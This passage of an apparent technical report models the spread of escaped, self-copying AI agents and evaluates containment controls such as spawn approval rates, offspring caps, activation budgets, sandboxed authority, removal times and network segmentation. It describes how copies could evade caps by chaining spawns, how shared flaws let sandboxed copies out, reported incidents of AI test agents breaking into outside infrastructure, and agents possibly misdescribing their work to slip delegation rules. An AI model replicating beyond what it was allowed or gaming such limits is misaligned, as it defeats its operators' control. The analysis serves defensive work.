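When spread is even, a thousand times as many introductions lowers the largest acceptable R only from 0.88 to 0.81, because beyond the cut-off size a small reduction in R makes large cascades far rarer. The size limit matters much more, since a limit one-tenth as large roughly triples the necessary gap between R and one.

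### What ignorance of k costs

In the original case, R could be as high as 0.78 if k were 1, but only 0.29 if k were 0.01. An operator who doesn't know how uneven the spread is can use only the average. An introduction has R/(1 − R) descendants on average, so the chance that it has 499 or more is at most that average divided by 499. To keep this bound below one in a million, R must be below about 0.0005.

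No argument can improve on that figure without more information. If each copy has a one in a million chance of starting 499 others and otherwise starts none, R is 0.0005 and the chance of reaching 500 copies is exactly one in a million. Evidence about k can therefore justify a target that operators might meet instead of one that would rule out nearly all copying, even when small samples give wide intervals.

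A power-law tail causes a similar problem. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that κ is 2 and one copy in 100,000 starts more than 100 others. The highest R allowed under the single-large-jump formula is then only about 0.26. If one copy in 10,000 starts more than 100 others, no R is low enough, because the introduction itself has a four-in-a-million chance of starting more than 500 copies directly. The operator would have to limit how many copies any one copy can start.

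The target is also too lax if prolific copies tend to start other prolific copies. In simulations with an average of 0.9 and k = 1, *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) found that even a weak correlation of this kind raised the size of a one-in-100 outbreak from about 100 cases to about 1,000. A strong enough correlation sustained epidemics even with the average below one.

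### Bounding the chance of bad conditions

Shared shocks undermine the calculation more seriously. Suppose that one introduction in 1,000 happens under conditions that give R = 2 throughout the cascade, and that the other 999 produce no copies. The average R over introductions is then 0.002, far below the calculated limit of 0.60. But with 10,000 introductions a year, about ten happen under the bad conditions, and with Poisson offspring about eight of those ten cascades keep growing instead of dying out.

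No practical target for the average can prevent this. To guarantee that the chance stays at one in a million under shocks of this kind, the average would have to be about 2.5 in a million, which means essentially no copying. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on the probability of conditions in which R is above one.

How strict the limit on bad conditions must be depends on whether introductions share the same conditions. If each introduction meets bad conditions independently, no more than about one in 800,000 may do so. If one software release sets the conditions for all of the year's introductions, the chance of a bad release may be no more than 1%. The second limit looks much easier to meet, but after a bad release about 8,000 introductions would take off together.

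The share of introductions made under conditions that leave R below one also needs a limit. At R = 0.9 with even spread, about one introduction in 2,900 reaches 500 copies. To keep the overall rate to about one in a million, at most one introduction in 340 can happen under those conditions, even if none of the others spread.

An operator can divide the 1% tolerance between shocks and ordinary bad luck. Reserving half of it for shocks lowers the acceptable R only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59 at k = 0.1. Showing that shocks are that rare is difficult. By the 3/N rule, confirming that a release has at most a 0.5% chance of creating bad conditions would take about 600 independent releases without a failure. Few operators will ever have such a record, so they need protection that works whatever R turns out to be. Takashita points out that a finite budget for the total number of agent activations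 contains even a supercritical population, provided the harness can enforce it.

### When introductions keep coming

A limit on each cascade does not limit the number of copies across all cascades. Suppose an authorized population releases φ uncontained copies per generation. If U copies are running now, the next generation will contain RU + φ on average. The expected number stops changing when U = RU + φ, so it settles at

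φ/(1 − R).

In the planning case, 10,000 introductions a year amount to about 27 per generation if a generation lasts one day. At R = 0.60, about 68 uncontained copies are running on a typical day, even though each cascade dies out. The standard deviation is about 22 copies if k is 0.1 and introductions arrive at random. *On aggregation of subcritical Galton-Watson branching processes with regularly varying immigration* (2019) gives the general condition for the number to settle into one stable distribution, which is that R is below one and extremely large batches of arrivals are not too common.

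Cadotte's source–sink model shows what happens when the authorized population grows. Let that population start at H and multiply by a factor a, above one, in every generation, and let each authorized agent release c uncontained copies on average. After t generations, the expected number of uncontained copies is approximately

Hc × aᵗ/(a − R).

The number of uncontained copies therefore grows at the same rate as the authorized population. Lowering R reduces the multiplier 1/(a − R) but cannot stop the growth. For example, if a population of 1,000 authorized agents grows by 5% per generation, with one release per 1,000 agents, and R is 0.8, there will be about four uncontained copies for every 1,000 authorized agents. After 100 generations, there will be about 131,500 authorized agents and 526 uncontained copies.

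The same effect occurs in diseases that people catch from animals. In *The structure of infectious disease outbreaks across the animal-human interface*, Singh, Schneider and Myers (2013) found that large human outbreaks are possible even when R among people is below one, and that the risk depends strongly on R among the animals.

Slowing the releases may not be enough to limit the total number of copies. Cadotte considers releases that decline as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The number of copies running at once tends to zero, but the total number that ever run grows without limit, because the sum of those fractions does. The expected total is finite only if the releases add up to a finite number.

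The result concerns expected numbers. It assumes that R stays fixed and that uncontained copies neither rejoin the authorized population nor help one another. Cadotte proposes experiments to test such a population but does not report running them.

Growth in introductions affects the two kinds of target very differently. If introductions double every year for ten years, the planning case goes from 10,000 a year to about ten million. At k = 0.1, the operator can keep the chance of a 500-copy cascade at 1% a year by lowering R from 0.60 to 0.50, but the expected number of uncontained copies per year still rises about 800-fold.

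### Cadotte's certificate for expected burden

Cadotte also derives an expected-burden certificate, which is a guarantee about the burden from escapes. *Burden* is any quantity the operator wants to limit, such as the number of escapes or the work of dealing with them. The certificate is the product of the expected number of opportunities to escape, the chance of an escape at each one, and the most that an escape can add to the burden.

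To limit the number of opportunities, the certificate requires the authorized population, suitably weighted, to shrink on average in every generation. If it starts with weight W, keeps at most a fraction q each time and admits outside agents with a total weight of at most S, the expected number of opportunities is at most (W + S)/(1 − q). The expected burden is therefore at most

b + εd(W + S)/(1 − q),

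where b is the burden with no escapes, ε is here the highest chance of escape per opportunity and d is the highest cost per escape.

In Cadotte's example, a service runs 100 coding agents in two pools. Each agent makes one attempt to create a successor and then leaves. A scheduler chooses which pool may create authorized successors, and these go to the other pool. An eligible agent has at most a 75% chance of succeeding, so whatever the scheduler does, the expected total number of attempts is at most 100 + 75 + 56 + …, or 400.

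| | Chance of escape per attempt | Quarantine work per escape | Expected work per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 1% | 4 units | 0.04 units |
| Pool 2 | 5% | 1 unit | 0.05 units |

No attempt has an expected cost above 0.05 units, so the expected total is at most 20 units. This bound treats the two pools separately. Applying the highest chance and the highest cost to every attempt gives 0.2 units each and a total of 80, which is also a valid bound but a looser one, because neither pool allows an attempt with both. The bound of 20 is close to the worst case that Cadotte calculates, about 18 units when the scheduler alternates between the pools. If opening a quarantine case at the first escape costs one extra unit, the bound rises to 21.

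The certificate holds even if escapes depend on earlier events and the scheduler reacts to those events, but it requires reliable limits on the chance and cost of every escape. The 20-unit figure also assumes that the service quarantines each escaped copy before it can reproduce. If escaped copies instead had R = 0.6, and each descendant cost as much to deal with as the original, the bound would be 50 units.

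The requirement that the authorized population shrink is also restrictive, because it suits a large job that winds down but not a service that runs indefinitely. If the example admitted just one new agent per generation, the expected burden would keep growing by at least 0.04 units each generation. Cadotte accepts that checking the assumptions for real agents at scale is an open problem.

### Expected harm or the chance of a catastrophe

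Cadotte notes that the expected burden can be low even when there is a small chance of disaster. If we know only that the expected burden is 20 units, the chance of 2,000 units or more could be as high as 1%.

A bound based on the average alone is often very loose. In the planning case at R = 0.60, the expected total is 25,000 copies a year. From that figure alone, the operator can be 99% sure only that the total will stay below 2.5 million. If the cascades are independent and k is 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of about 800, and the operator can be 99% sure it will stay below about 27,000. The loose bound is still useful because it holds even when the cascades are not independent.

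The controls that best limit expected harm can differ from those that best limit the chance of a large cascade. Suppose an operator with 10,000 introductions a year must choose between two sets of controls.

| | R | Spread | Expected copies a year | Chance of a cascade of 500 or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.8 | Even | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Second set | 0.7 | k = 0.1 | 33,000 | 41% |

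If every copy does the same harm, the second set is better because it reduces the expected harm by a third. An operator who mainly fears a 500-copy cascade should choose the first set.

The disagreement disappears if the operator accounts realistically for the extra harm of a large cascade. The second set results in about 17,000 fewer copies a year but produces about one large cascade every two years. If such a cascade does more extra harm than about 32,000 scattered copies, the first set is also better on expected harm. It might well do so, since a few copies on each of many networks are routine to clean up, whereas 500 on one network may be more than its staff can handle.

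Harm can also grow faster than cascade size without any sudden jump. If it grows with the square of the size, the expected harm depends on the variance in spread as well as the average. At R = 0.8, the expected harm per introduction is 125 units with even spread and 925 with uneven spread (k = 0.1), where a cascade of one copy does one unit of harm. An operator with uneven spread would have to lower R to about 0.65 to bring the expected harm down to 125 units. With a power-law tail of κ = 2 or less, the expected squared size is infinite, so the expected harm depends mainly on how large a cascade can physically become.

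Some harms jump once a cascade reaches a certain size, as with the lineages that grow only once they have enough partners. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) also argues that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for take-off. Operators who suspect such a threshold should set the size limit below it. Other costs grow more slowly than cascade size, such as the fee for opening a quarantine case in Cadotte's example. For those costs, the number of introductions matters more than the rare large cascades.

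Cadotte also warns against equating burden with harm to people. Authorized agents can do damage without any escapes, so concluding that a limit on escapes protects people requires separate evidence linking escapes to harm.

Under a single size limit of 500 copies, a cascade of 499 is acceptable and one of 501 counts as no better than a take-off. An operator can make this cutoff less abrupt by also limiting expected harm, and by setting several size limits with stricter tolerances for larger cascades. If copies are independent and k is 0.1, the higher limits don't require a lower R, because an R low enough to make a cascade of 500 copies a one in a million event already makes one of 5,000 practically impossible. The higher limits matter when there are shared shocks or power-law tails, which can make a cascade of 5,000 copies almost as likely as one of 500, or only about a hundred times rarer.

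## Limits on spawning inside a managed system

In a managed system, an operator runs the harness and can see and refuse every request to start a new copy. The operator can refuse a share of the requests, cap how many copies each copy starts, or cap the total number of copies. The operator can also let copies multiply but withhold the access they would need to do serious harm. Containing copies on outside machines requires other methods.

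### Refusing a share of requests

In Takashita's spawning model, the threshold approval rate is 1/b when each agent makes b requests. The table shows the share of simulated runs that reached 100,000 agents, which counted as escape.

| Requests per agent | Threshold approval rate | Runs that escaped at R = 0.9 | At R = 1.1 | At R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 33% | 89% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 23% | 72% |
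| 8 | 12.5% | 0% | 21% | 65% |

In the bottom right cell, the harness refuses 81% of requests, but most runs still escape. Takashita points out that someone who approves only the requests that look reasonable is setting an approval rate without measuring it.

Refusing more requests is well worth it even when R is below one, despite Takashita's remark that refusal is unnecessary in that case. At R = 0.9 with eight requests per agent, cascade sizes have a standard deviation of 28, and about one cascade in 60 reaches 100 copies. Halving the approval rate from 11.3% to 5.6% cuts that chance to about one in 100 trillion.

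A harness that stores its refusals would break the model's assumption that approvals are independent, but it could help by automatically rejecting repeated requests. Storing approvals is more dangerous. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which covers Anthropic's coding agent, describes how a user can grant a background agent's permission request for the whole session rather than a single call. If spawn approvals worked that way, one careless approval would raise R for every later copy.

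The average approval rate could hide this kind of shared shock. Suppose a harness approves 8% of spawn requests in 95% of sessions and 50% in the rest, for an average of about 10%. If each agent makes eight requests, that average is below the 12.5% at which R reaches one, but R is 4 in one session in 20.

A more basic weakness is that the agent, not the operator, decides how often to request helpers. If each agent keeps asking until it has two helpers, R is 2 at any approval rate above zero, and a stricter harness only makes the agents ask more often. Refusing a share of requests works only if something also limits the number of requests.

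### Limiting attempts, as with worms

Network engineers worked out such a limit for computer worms twenty years ago. A scanning worm tries random internet addresses to find vulnerable machines. If each infected machine can try at most M addresses, and a fraction p of addresses lead to a vulnerable machine, then R is at most Mp. Sellke and colleagues therefore proposed limiting how many different addresses any machine may contact over weeks or months. A machine that reaches the limit goes offline for a thorough check before it returns with its counter reset to zero.

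The main example is Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 web servers in under 14 hours in July 2001. With about 360,000 vulnerable machines among the 4.3 billion possible addresses, R, the average number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect, stays below one if each scans fewer than 11,930 addresses. A limit of 10,000 scans gives an R of 0.84. Starting from ten infected machines, the total number infected then has a 99% chance of staying below 360 and a 95% chance of staying below 150. With a limit of 5,000, it has a 95% chance of staying below 27.

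The limit would have disrupted ordinary use very little. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, during a period with no known worm. They found that 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A limit of 5,000 would have stopped none of them. The operator doesn't need to recognise the worm, since the same limit applies to every machine.

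Normal use falls well below the threshold because random scanning is so inefficient. The analysis covers only worms that choose addresses completely at random. An AI agent would probably choose better, and if 5% of its attempts succeeded, the limit would have to be 20 addresses, which ordinary browsing could easily exceed. The operator has more control over spawn requests, because p is the harness's approval rate. An operator who approves 10% of requests can allow eight requests per copy and keep R at or below 0.8, however persistent the copies are.

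*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposed limiting how fast a machine can connect to new machines, because an infected machine contacts as many others as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to those it has used recently. Twycross and Williamson built this throttle and tested it on real worms in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (2003). Connections to the last five machines contacted go through at once. Requests for any other machine join a queue, from which the throttle releases one destination a second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all new connections. A false alarm usually delays a legitimate user only briefly.

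The throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after it had made one connection. A test worm that tried 20 connections a second lasted 5.4 seconds and made five. But a worm that tries fewer than one new address a second never builds up a queue. At just under that rate, an infected machine would pass Code Red's threshold of 11,930 addresses in about 3.3 hours. The throttle lowers R only if somebody removes the machine before it passes the threshold. Likewise, an agent limited to one copy an hour has no limit on its total number of offspring if nobody ever stops it.

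Twycross and Williamson also tested throttling only some of the machines in a network of 16. Without throttles, Nimda reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes, and throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three-quarters, it reached about half of the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all 16 it did not spread.

The branching model suggests why partial coverage reduces spread so little. If throttled machines infect no others and a share f of machines have the throttle, R is multiplied by 1 − f. A worm with an R of 10 would still have an R of 5 with half the machines covered, and its R would fall below one only with more than 90% covered. The same calculation applies when an operator exempts some sessions from a spawning limit.

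### Capping each copy's offspring

The harness can limit how many others each copy successfully starts, for example to five, rather than how many it requests. A copy that has reached the cap gains nothing by asking again. The cap also restricts the most prolific copies, which matters when some copies spread much more than others.

In the earlier case of R = 0.8 and k = 0.1, only about 4% of copies would start more than five others, but capping every copy at five lowers R to 0.54. An operator could get the same R by refusing a third of all requests at random. The cap refuses the same share, but only from that 4% of copies.

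| Control | R | Cut-off size | Chance of 100 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 416 | 0.90% |
| Random refusal of a third of requests | 0.54 | 48 | 0.05% |
| Cap of five per copy | 0.54 | 20 | 0.003% |

The average cascade has about 2.2 copies under either control, but a cascade of 100 is 16 times less likely with the cap. Random refusal reduces every copy's expected offspring by the same factor, so the unevenness remains and k is still 0.1. The cap removes the largest offspring numbers, which halves the variance from 3.4 to 1.7. It also removes any power-law tail, which random refusal leaves largely in place.

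A cap can lower R from above one to below one. At R = 1.5 and k = 0.1, a cap of five new copies per copy lowers R to 0.75, because a few copies cause so much of the spread. But if spread is even, fewer than one copy in 200 would start more than five others, so the same cap only lowers R to 1.49, and a cascade still takes off more than half the time. An operator who doesn't know k can't tell which of these results to expect.

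Copies may also adapt to a cap. An agent that needs 30 helpers but may start only five can have each of those five start five more, reaching the same total over two generations. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* describes a similar tactic for worms. Defenders can find infected machines efficiently by looking for those that infected the most others, but a worm's designer could defeat this by capping how many machines each one infects. The cap wouldn't greatly slow the spread, because once R is well above one, a worm can spread through many machines that each infect a few others instead of relying on a few that infect many.

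The cap also most restricts legitimate coordinators, whose job may be to divide a large task among dozens of helpers. The operator could give those agents a higher cap, as long as the copies they start don't inherit it.

### Capping the total

A limit on the total number of copies in a cascade works for any value of R, because the harness rejects every further spawn request once the cascade reaches the limit. It requires no estimate of k and no assumption that copies are independent, and it still holds if copies improve or help one another.

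Takashita simulated a budget of 4,096 activations at R = 2, where about 90% of cascades escape without a budget. With the budget, none escaped, because a cascade limited to 4,096 agents can't reach 100,000. Most of the cascades that would have escaped would instead have used up the whole budget, so an operator who can't tolerate 500 copies has to set the budget below 500. To limit the total, the budget also has to cover all the cascades together, because 1,000 introductions with a budget of 400 each could still produce 400,000 copies.

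The cost to legitimate work depends on how uneven that work is. Suppose useful jobs also grow by spawning, with R = 0.8.

| Budget per job | Spread | Jobs that hit the limit | Copies refused, as a share of all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Even | one in 700 | 0.9% |
| 100 | k = 0.1 | one in 110 | 26% |
| 500 | k = 0.1 | one in 1,400 | 4% |

With uneven spread, a budget of 100 interrupts fewer than 1% of jobs but prevents a quarter of the work, because the largest jobs contain so many copies. The interrupted jobs may be the ones users care about most. An operator could let a person extend the budget when it runs out, but if people nearly always approve the extension, the budget will hardly limit anything.

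If each copy keeps its own count, a budget caps only that copy's offspring and does not limit the total. Suppose the first copy has a budget of 100 and every copy it starts receives a fresh budget of 100. The next two generations can then contain 100 + 10,000 copies. The harness must either keep one shared count or make each parent divide its remaining budget among its offspring. A parent with a budget of 100 could start four copies and give each a budget of 24, since the four copies and their combined budget of 96 add up to 100.

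The harness also has to update a shared count at the moment it approves each new copy. If ten copies each ask to spawn another at the same time, and the harness checks the count for all of them before recording any approvals, it can approve ten new copies when the limit leaves room for only one.

Many agent frameworks limit how many agents can run at once, rather than how many can be created in total. Claude Code by default allows 20 subagents to run at once and three layers of nesting. When one subagent finishes, another can take its place, so if each ran for ten minutes, the limit would allow 2,880 subagents a day. According to the handbook, resumed subagents count toward the limit but aren't blocked by it, so the number running can exceed 20, and sessions in a mode called ultracode don't enforce the limit.

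*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) and *EffGen* (2026) describe frameworks that also stop at a depth of three by default. At R = 0.8 and k = 0.1, allowing only three generations after the introduction lowers the average cascade from five copies to about three, and the standard deviation from 30 to 8. A depth limit also prevents endless growth when R is above one, but it doesn't stop a single copy from starting 500 others. Adding a lifetime cap of five offspring per copy would limit every cascade to 156 copies (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). EffGen's limit of five applies only to agents running at the same time, so it doesn't guarantee that maximum.

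*LCM* (2026) replaces the depth limit with a rule that a subagent starting another must state which part of its task it is handing over and which part it will keep. Without this rule, an agent might pass its whole task to a helper, which could do the same, and the chain might never end. If the task really shrinks at each step, the chain has to end. The paper reports no runaway delegation in its tests, but the rule relies on agents describing their work honestly, and an agent trying to copy itself might not.

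*Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, also finds that some operators use step counters as if they were spending caps. A step counter doesn't limit what each step costs, and if every new agent has its own counter, the counters don't limit the number of agents either.

### Limiting what a copy may do

The limits so far treat every copy as equally dangerous. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) separates a copy's ability to work from its authority to take actions that could do irreversible harm, such as deploying code or sending out private data. New copies start in a sandbox, where they can analyse a problem and draft solutions, but outside controls make such harm impossible. A gatekeeper decides which copies may act.

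Only copies with authority then count towards the relevant reproduction number. If each copy with authority produces m candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability s, that number is

R_A = ms.

With three candidates per copy, R_A is below one if fewer than a third of candidates receive authority. If a quarter receive it, R_A is 0.75, and an average of four copies per cascade hold authority at some point, including the first.

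Wang then assumes that each copy with authority independently has a small chance of causing a catastrophe. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the cascade, assuming Poisson offspring. The lower figure in the middle row comes from Wang's formula.

| R_A | If each copy's chance is 0.5% | If each copy's chance is 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.7% | 0.45% |
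| 1.4 | 51.9% | 51.1% |

At R_A = 0.6, making each copy 500 times safer makes the cascade about 500 times safer. At R_A = 1.4, the same improvement makes almost no difference, because about half of all cascades grow without limit, and some copy in each of those eventually causes the catastrophe.

Below the threshold, the chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance per copy times the average cascade size, 1/(1 − R_A), and it hardly depends on k. Uneven spread matters much less here than in earlier sections because one catastrophe and fifty count as the same outcome in the table. An operator worried about many copies causing harm at once still has to consider the chance of very large cascades.

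A particular cascade may be much larger than average, so Wang doesn't rely on R_A alone. The gatekeeper also keeps a fixed risk budget for the whole cascade. Before each dangerous action, it deducts an upper limit on the chance that the action will cause a catastrophe, and it refuses any action whose deduction would exceed what remains. The total chance of a catastrophe therefore cannot exceed the budget, even if the copies influence one another or the cascade grows unexpectedly.

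A risk budget of 5%, with 1% charged per dangerous action, limits every cascade to five such actions. If each copy with authority takes one action, keeping the average to five would require R_A to be 0.8 or less, but with even spread, about a fifth of cascades would still exceed five.

Because copies in the sandbox use none of the risk budget, the system can explore more options. Wang simulated a choice among candidate solutions of varying quality, using the same 5% budget and 1% charge. If every candidate used up 1% when it was created, the system could create only five. If only the chosen candidate used up 1%, the best number was 14, and the result was about 6% better after a deduction for the extra candidates. The candidates were invented, not real agents, so the size of the gain means little, but the reason for it is sound.

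The guarantee holds only if the gatekeeper deducts enough for the risk of each request, and selection can make the deductions too low. Suppose half of all requests carry no risk and half carry a 2% risk. A monitor that rates every request at 1% is right on average. But if agents handle the easy cases themselves and pass on only the difficult ones, all the requests that reach the gatekeeper may come from the risky half, and each would carry twice the risk deducted for it. Wang's method requires a limit on risk that remains valid after this selection, but Wang does not show how to obtain one for real agents.

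Current frameworks often give subagents their parent's authority by default. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, every subagent has the same tools and the same ability to spawn as its parent, and in EffGen subagents inherit their parent's tools unless the operator changes the setting. If those tools include dangerous ones, s is 1 and R_A is no lower than R. *SARC* (2026) proposes that a subagent should have only the authority shared by every agent in the chain above it. This prevents a copy from gaining powers that its parent lacked. But if every agent in the chain has broad authority, the newest copy will too, unless the operator narrows that authority somewhere.

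Removing tools by name may not be enough to limit what a new copy can do. Takashita's coding agent listed tools covering ten kinds of effect, including writing files, using the network and publishing. For five of the ten, removing every tool named for the purpose still left the effect available through the agent's general command line. The other five needed a credential that the command line did not have. Withholding credentials from new copies is therefore a more reliable way to limit their authority than removing tools.

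The sandbox must also keep its copies contained. OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone, but about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If one flaw lets every sandboxed copy out, the number of copies with authority can jump from a handful to the size of the sandbox population. Wang makes a similar point about a shared defect that causes a catastrophe whenever it is present. If the chance of such a defect is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is at least 1%, however safe each copy is otherwise.

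Even a perfect sandbox doesn't stop the copies inside it from multiplying. With three candidates per copy and no other limit, they could use up all the available computing power without gaining authority. Wang therefore calls for separate limits on computing power and on the number of copies running at once. An operator could set a high total limit for sandboxed copies and a much lower one for copies that can act. These limits would also restrict how many copies could get out if the sandbox failed.

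## Finding and removing copies on outside machines

Copies that get out of a managed system can end up on machines with many different owners. No harness approves their requests, and each hosting company, internet provider or device owner sees only a few of them. What these outsiders can mostly change is how long a copy runs. If copies start others at a steady rate,

R = new copies started per day × average number of days before removal.

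In the earlier calculation from Palisade's figures, a copy made 24 attempts a day, 5% of its targets were vulnerable, and 33% of attempts on those succeeded, which gives about 0.4 new copies a day. R is therefore 4 if copies last ten days on average, 1 if they last two and a half, and 0.8 if they last two. According to Cadotte, older modeling work on computer viruses and worms, including the 2003 paper *Internet Quarantine*, also found that defenders can contain an outbreak only if their response keeps pace with new infections.

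The ten days in that calculation is a median, but the formula uses the average. If removal times follow an exponential distribution, a median of ten days means an average of 14.4, and R is 5.8 instead of 4. Copies may also stop running without anyone removing them. The models that UK AISI compared on RepliBench struggled to keep their access to machines, though these models are older than those in the 2026 experiments.

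### Why the slowest removals matter most

Defenders who remove copies in two days on average can face very different risks, depending on how much removal times vary. Copies that last longer start more new copies, so variation in lifetimes makes spread uneven. If every copy has the same lifetime, spread is even, and the number of new copies each one starts follows a Poisson distribution. If lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the dispersion parameter k is 1. In every row of the table, copies start 0.4 new copies a day and last two days on average, so R is 0.8.

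| Time before removal | Cut-off size | Chance of 100 or more copies | Chance of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two days | 43 | 0.14% | 1.6 in 100 million |
| Anything from zero to four days, all equally likely | 55 | 0.23% | 2 in 10 million |
| Exponential | 80 | 0.40% | 4 in a million |
| One day for 95% of copies, 21 days for 5% | 218 | 0.8% | 0.02% |

The second row of the table applies if defenders check every machine once every four days and never miss a copy. The third row applies if they check each machine at random times, once every two days on average. The fixed schedule makes a cascade of 500 copies about 20 times less likely with half as many checks, because random timing leaves some machines unchecked for a week or more.

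The last row would look best on many security reports because the median copy lasts only a day. Using that median in the formula gives an R of 0.4 and an expected cascade of fewer than two copies, but the true average is five.

Suppose the defenders in the last row can make only one improvement. If they halve the removal time for the 95% of copies they already remove quickly, R falls to 0.61 and the cut-off size to 64. If they instead find the other 5% within a week, R falls to 0.52 and the cut-off size to 10. A firm upper limit on how long any copy can survive therefore helps more here than removing the easy copies faster.

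The table assumes that a copy's lifetime does not depend on its parent's. That is reasonable if some copies last longer because they landed on neglected machines by chance. But if they last longer because they hide well, and they pass on the method, then a line of copies that each survive 21 days has an R of 8.4. Cadotte compares this with antimicrobial treatment, which can clear susceptible pathogens while resistant ones survive and cause later infections. After a clean-up, defenders should check how long the remaining copies have been running as well as how many there are.

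### Spread before discovery

Removing a copy doesn't undo the copying it did before anyone could have detected it. Epidemiologists face the same limit with infections that spread before symptoms appear. Suppose each copy would start four others on average if left alone. If more than a quarter of those start before the original can be detected, R stays above one even if defenders remove every copy as soon as they can detect it.

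A copy that spreads at a steady rate takes two and a half days to start that quarter of its offspring. But it may well try the easiest targets first, such as machines that share a password with its host. If it starts half of its offspring on the first day, removing it after 24 hours leaves R at 2. No realistic gain in removal speed will then be enough, so defenders have to make copying harder.

The 2026 incidents suggest that discovery can be slow even at organisations with strong technical staff. *Share-Borne AI Virus* notes that OpenAI's agents operated inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for days before anyone detected them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company discovered its models' break-ins by reviewing its test transcripts, but nobody has such transcripts for a copy that runs an open model on a stranger's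 machine.

Some harm is also irreversible by the time defenders find the copy. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study groups of agents that share a model. They prove that detection can't lower the risk of irreversible actions, however good it is, which follows almost directly from their assumption that detection always comes after the action. In a cascade, though, removing a copy early still prevents whatever its descendants would have done.

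### Patching and mixed software

Many of the defences against ordinary malware still apply to AI copies. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who criticised Palisade for using easy targets, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has been copying itself between machines for decades. Michael Bailey told Engadget that the right response to AI worms is much like existing practice, including patching, isolation and good passwords. He also expects misbehaving agents to struggle against hardened devices.

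Patching reduces the share of machines that are vulnerable, which lowers R in proportion. If R is 4, owners have to protect more than three-quarters of the vulnerable machines to bring it below one. Patching is less effective against an agent that works out a separate attack for each machine, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built. Suppose every vulnerable machine has two usable flaws, and owners fix half of all flaws at random. A worm that relies on one of the flaws loses half its targets, but an agent that can use either loses only the quarter where owners fixed both.

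Fixing a whole class of weaknesses at once avoids part of this problem. Britain, for example, bans easily guessable default passwords on internet-connected devices, a rule Anthropic cites as a model in its October 2026 proposals. Such rules mostly help with new devices, so the share of vulnerable machines falls only as people replace old ones.

Using a mixture of software mainly protects against shared shocks, but it raises the chance that some machines are vulnerable. Suppose each operating system has a 1% chance a year of a flaw that lets copies into every machine running it. If all machines run one system, there is a 1% chance each year that all of them are vulnerable. If half run a second system with independent flaws, the chance that at least half the machines are vulnerable rises to about 2%, but the chance that all of them are falls to one in 10,000.

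Whether that is a good trade depends on R. If R is 1.5 when every machine is vulnerable, it falls to 0.75 when half of them are, and cascades die out in nearly all of the bad years. If R is 4 when every machine is vulnerable, it falls only to 2. Large outbreaks then happen twice as often, though each reaches about 40% of the machines instead of 98%. An operator with a limit of 500 copies on a network of 10,000 machines would be worse off, because outbreaks of either size exceed the limit. The calculation also assumes that a copy meets both kinds of machine at random and that the flaws are independent. The evidence that different programs fail alike gives some reason to doubt that the flaws are independent.

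### Dividing the network

Segmentation divides a network into parts that cannot reach one another, which limits the size of the largest possible cascade, whatever R is. Nagaraj and Lee analyse how a compromise spreads through a large random network of agents. Their equivalent of R is β, the average number of connections per agent multiplied by the chance that the compromise crosses a connection. When β is above one, an outbreak that takes off reaches a fraction S of the network, given by the earlier equation for a limited supply of targets.

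If the operator divides the network into m equal, unconnected segments, an outbreak that starts at a single point can reach only S/m of the whole. With 10,000 machines and β = 1.5, S is 58%, so an outbreak reaches about 5,800 machines in an undivided network and about 580 in one with ten segments.

Nagaraj and Lee warn that this limit applies to each starting point, so an attacker who starts an outbreak in every segment reaches the full 5,800 machines. Accidental introductions also weaken the limit. If ten introductions land at random among the ten segments, outbreaks take off in an average of between four and five segments and reach about 2,600 machines in all.

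In real networks, copies can also cross between segments. Suppose each copy in an outbreak of 580 has a small chance of starting a copy in another segment, and that copy takes off 58% of the time. The segments then behave like copies in a branching process. If one copy in 1,000 crosses, each lost segment causes the loss of 0.34 others on average, and the outbreak usually stays in one or two segments. If one copy in 200 crosses, the average is 1.7, and the outbreak can spread through the whole network. The threshold, where the average is one, is about one copy in 340. Fewer copies cross from smaller segments, because each contains fewer that might.

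Boundaries between machines may not stop messages between agents. Nagaraj and Lee also consider a compromised agent that persuades others to act on its instructions. If persuasion alone can sustain an outbreak, dividing the technical network no longer limits its size. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, for example, were connected only by the files their users exchanged. Nagaraj and Lee's results are for very large random networks with invented numbers, so they can guide design but don't guarantee the outcome for any particular company.

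### Watching the busiest hosts

Copies on well-connected machines tend to have the most offspring, so defenders who watch those machines reduce both the average spread and its unevenness. Suppose copies on 10% of machines would each start 4.4 others on average, and copies on the rest would each start 0.4, so R is again 0.8. The defenders have enough staff to watch a tenth of the machines and can halve a copy's lifetime on the machines they watch.

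| Machines watched | R | Cut-off size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 126 |
| A random tenth | 0.76 | 85 |
| The best-connected tenth | 0.58 | 13 |

When the defenders watch the best-connected tenth of machines, the ratio of the mean to the variance in copies' expected offspring also rises, and the equivalent k goes from 0.44 to 1.15. But the defenders have to know in advance which machines matter. This is fairly easy for a model that needs a large GPU, because few machines can host it. It is harder for a small file-based agent, because the important machine may be an ordinary laptop that holds an administrator's password.

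### Tracing a copy's relatives

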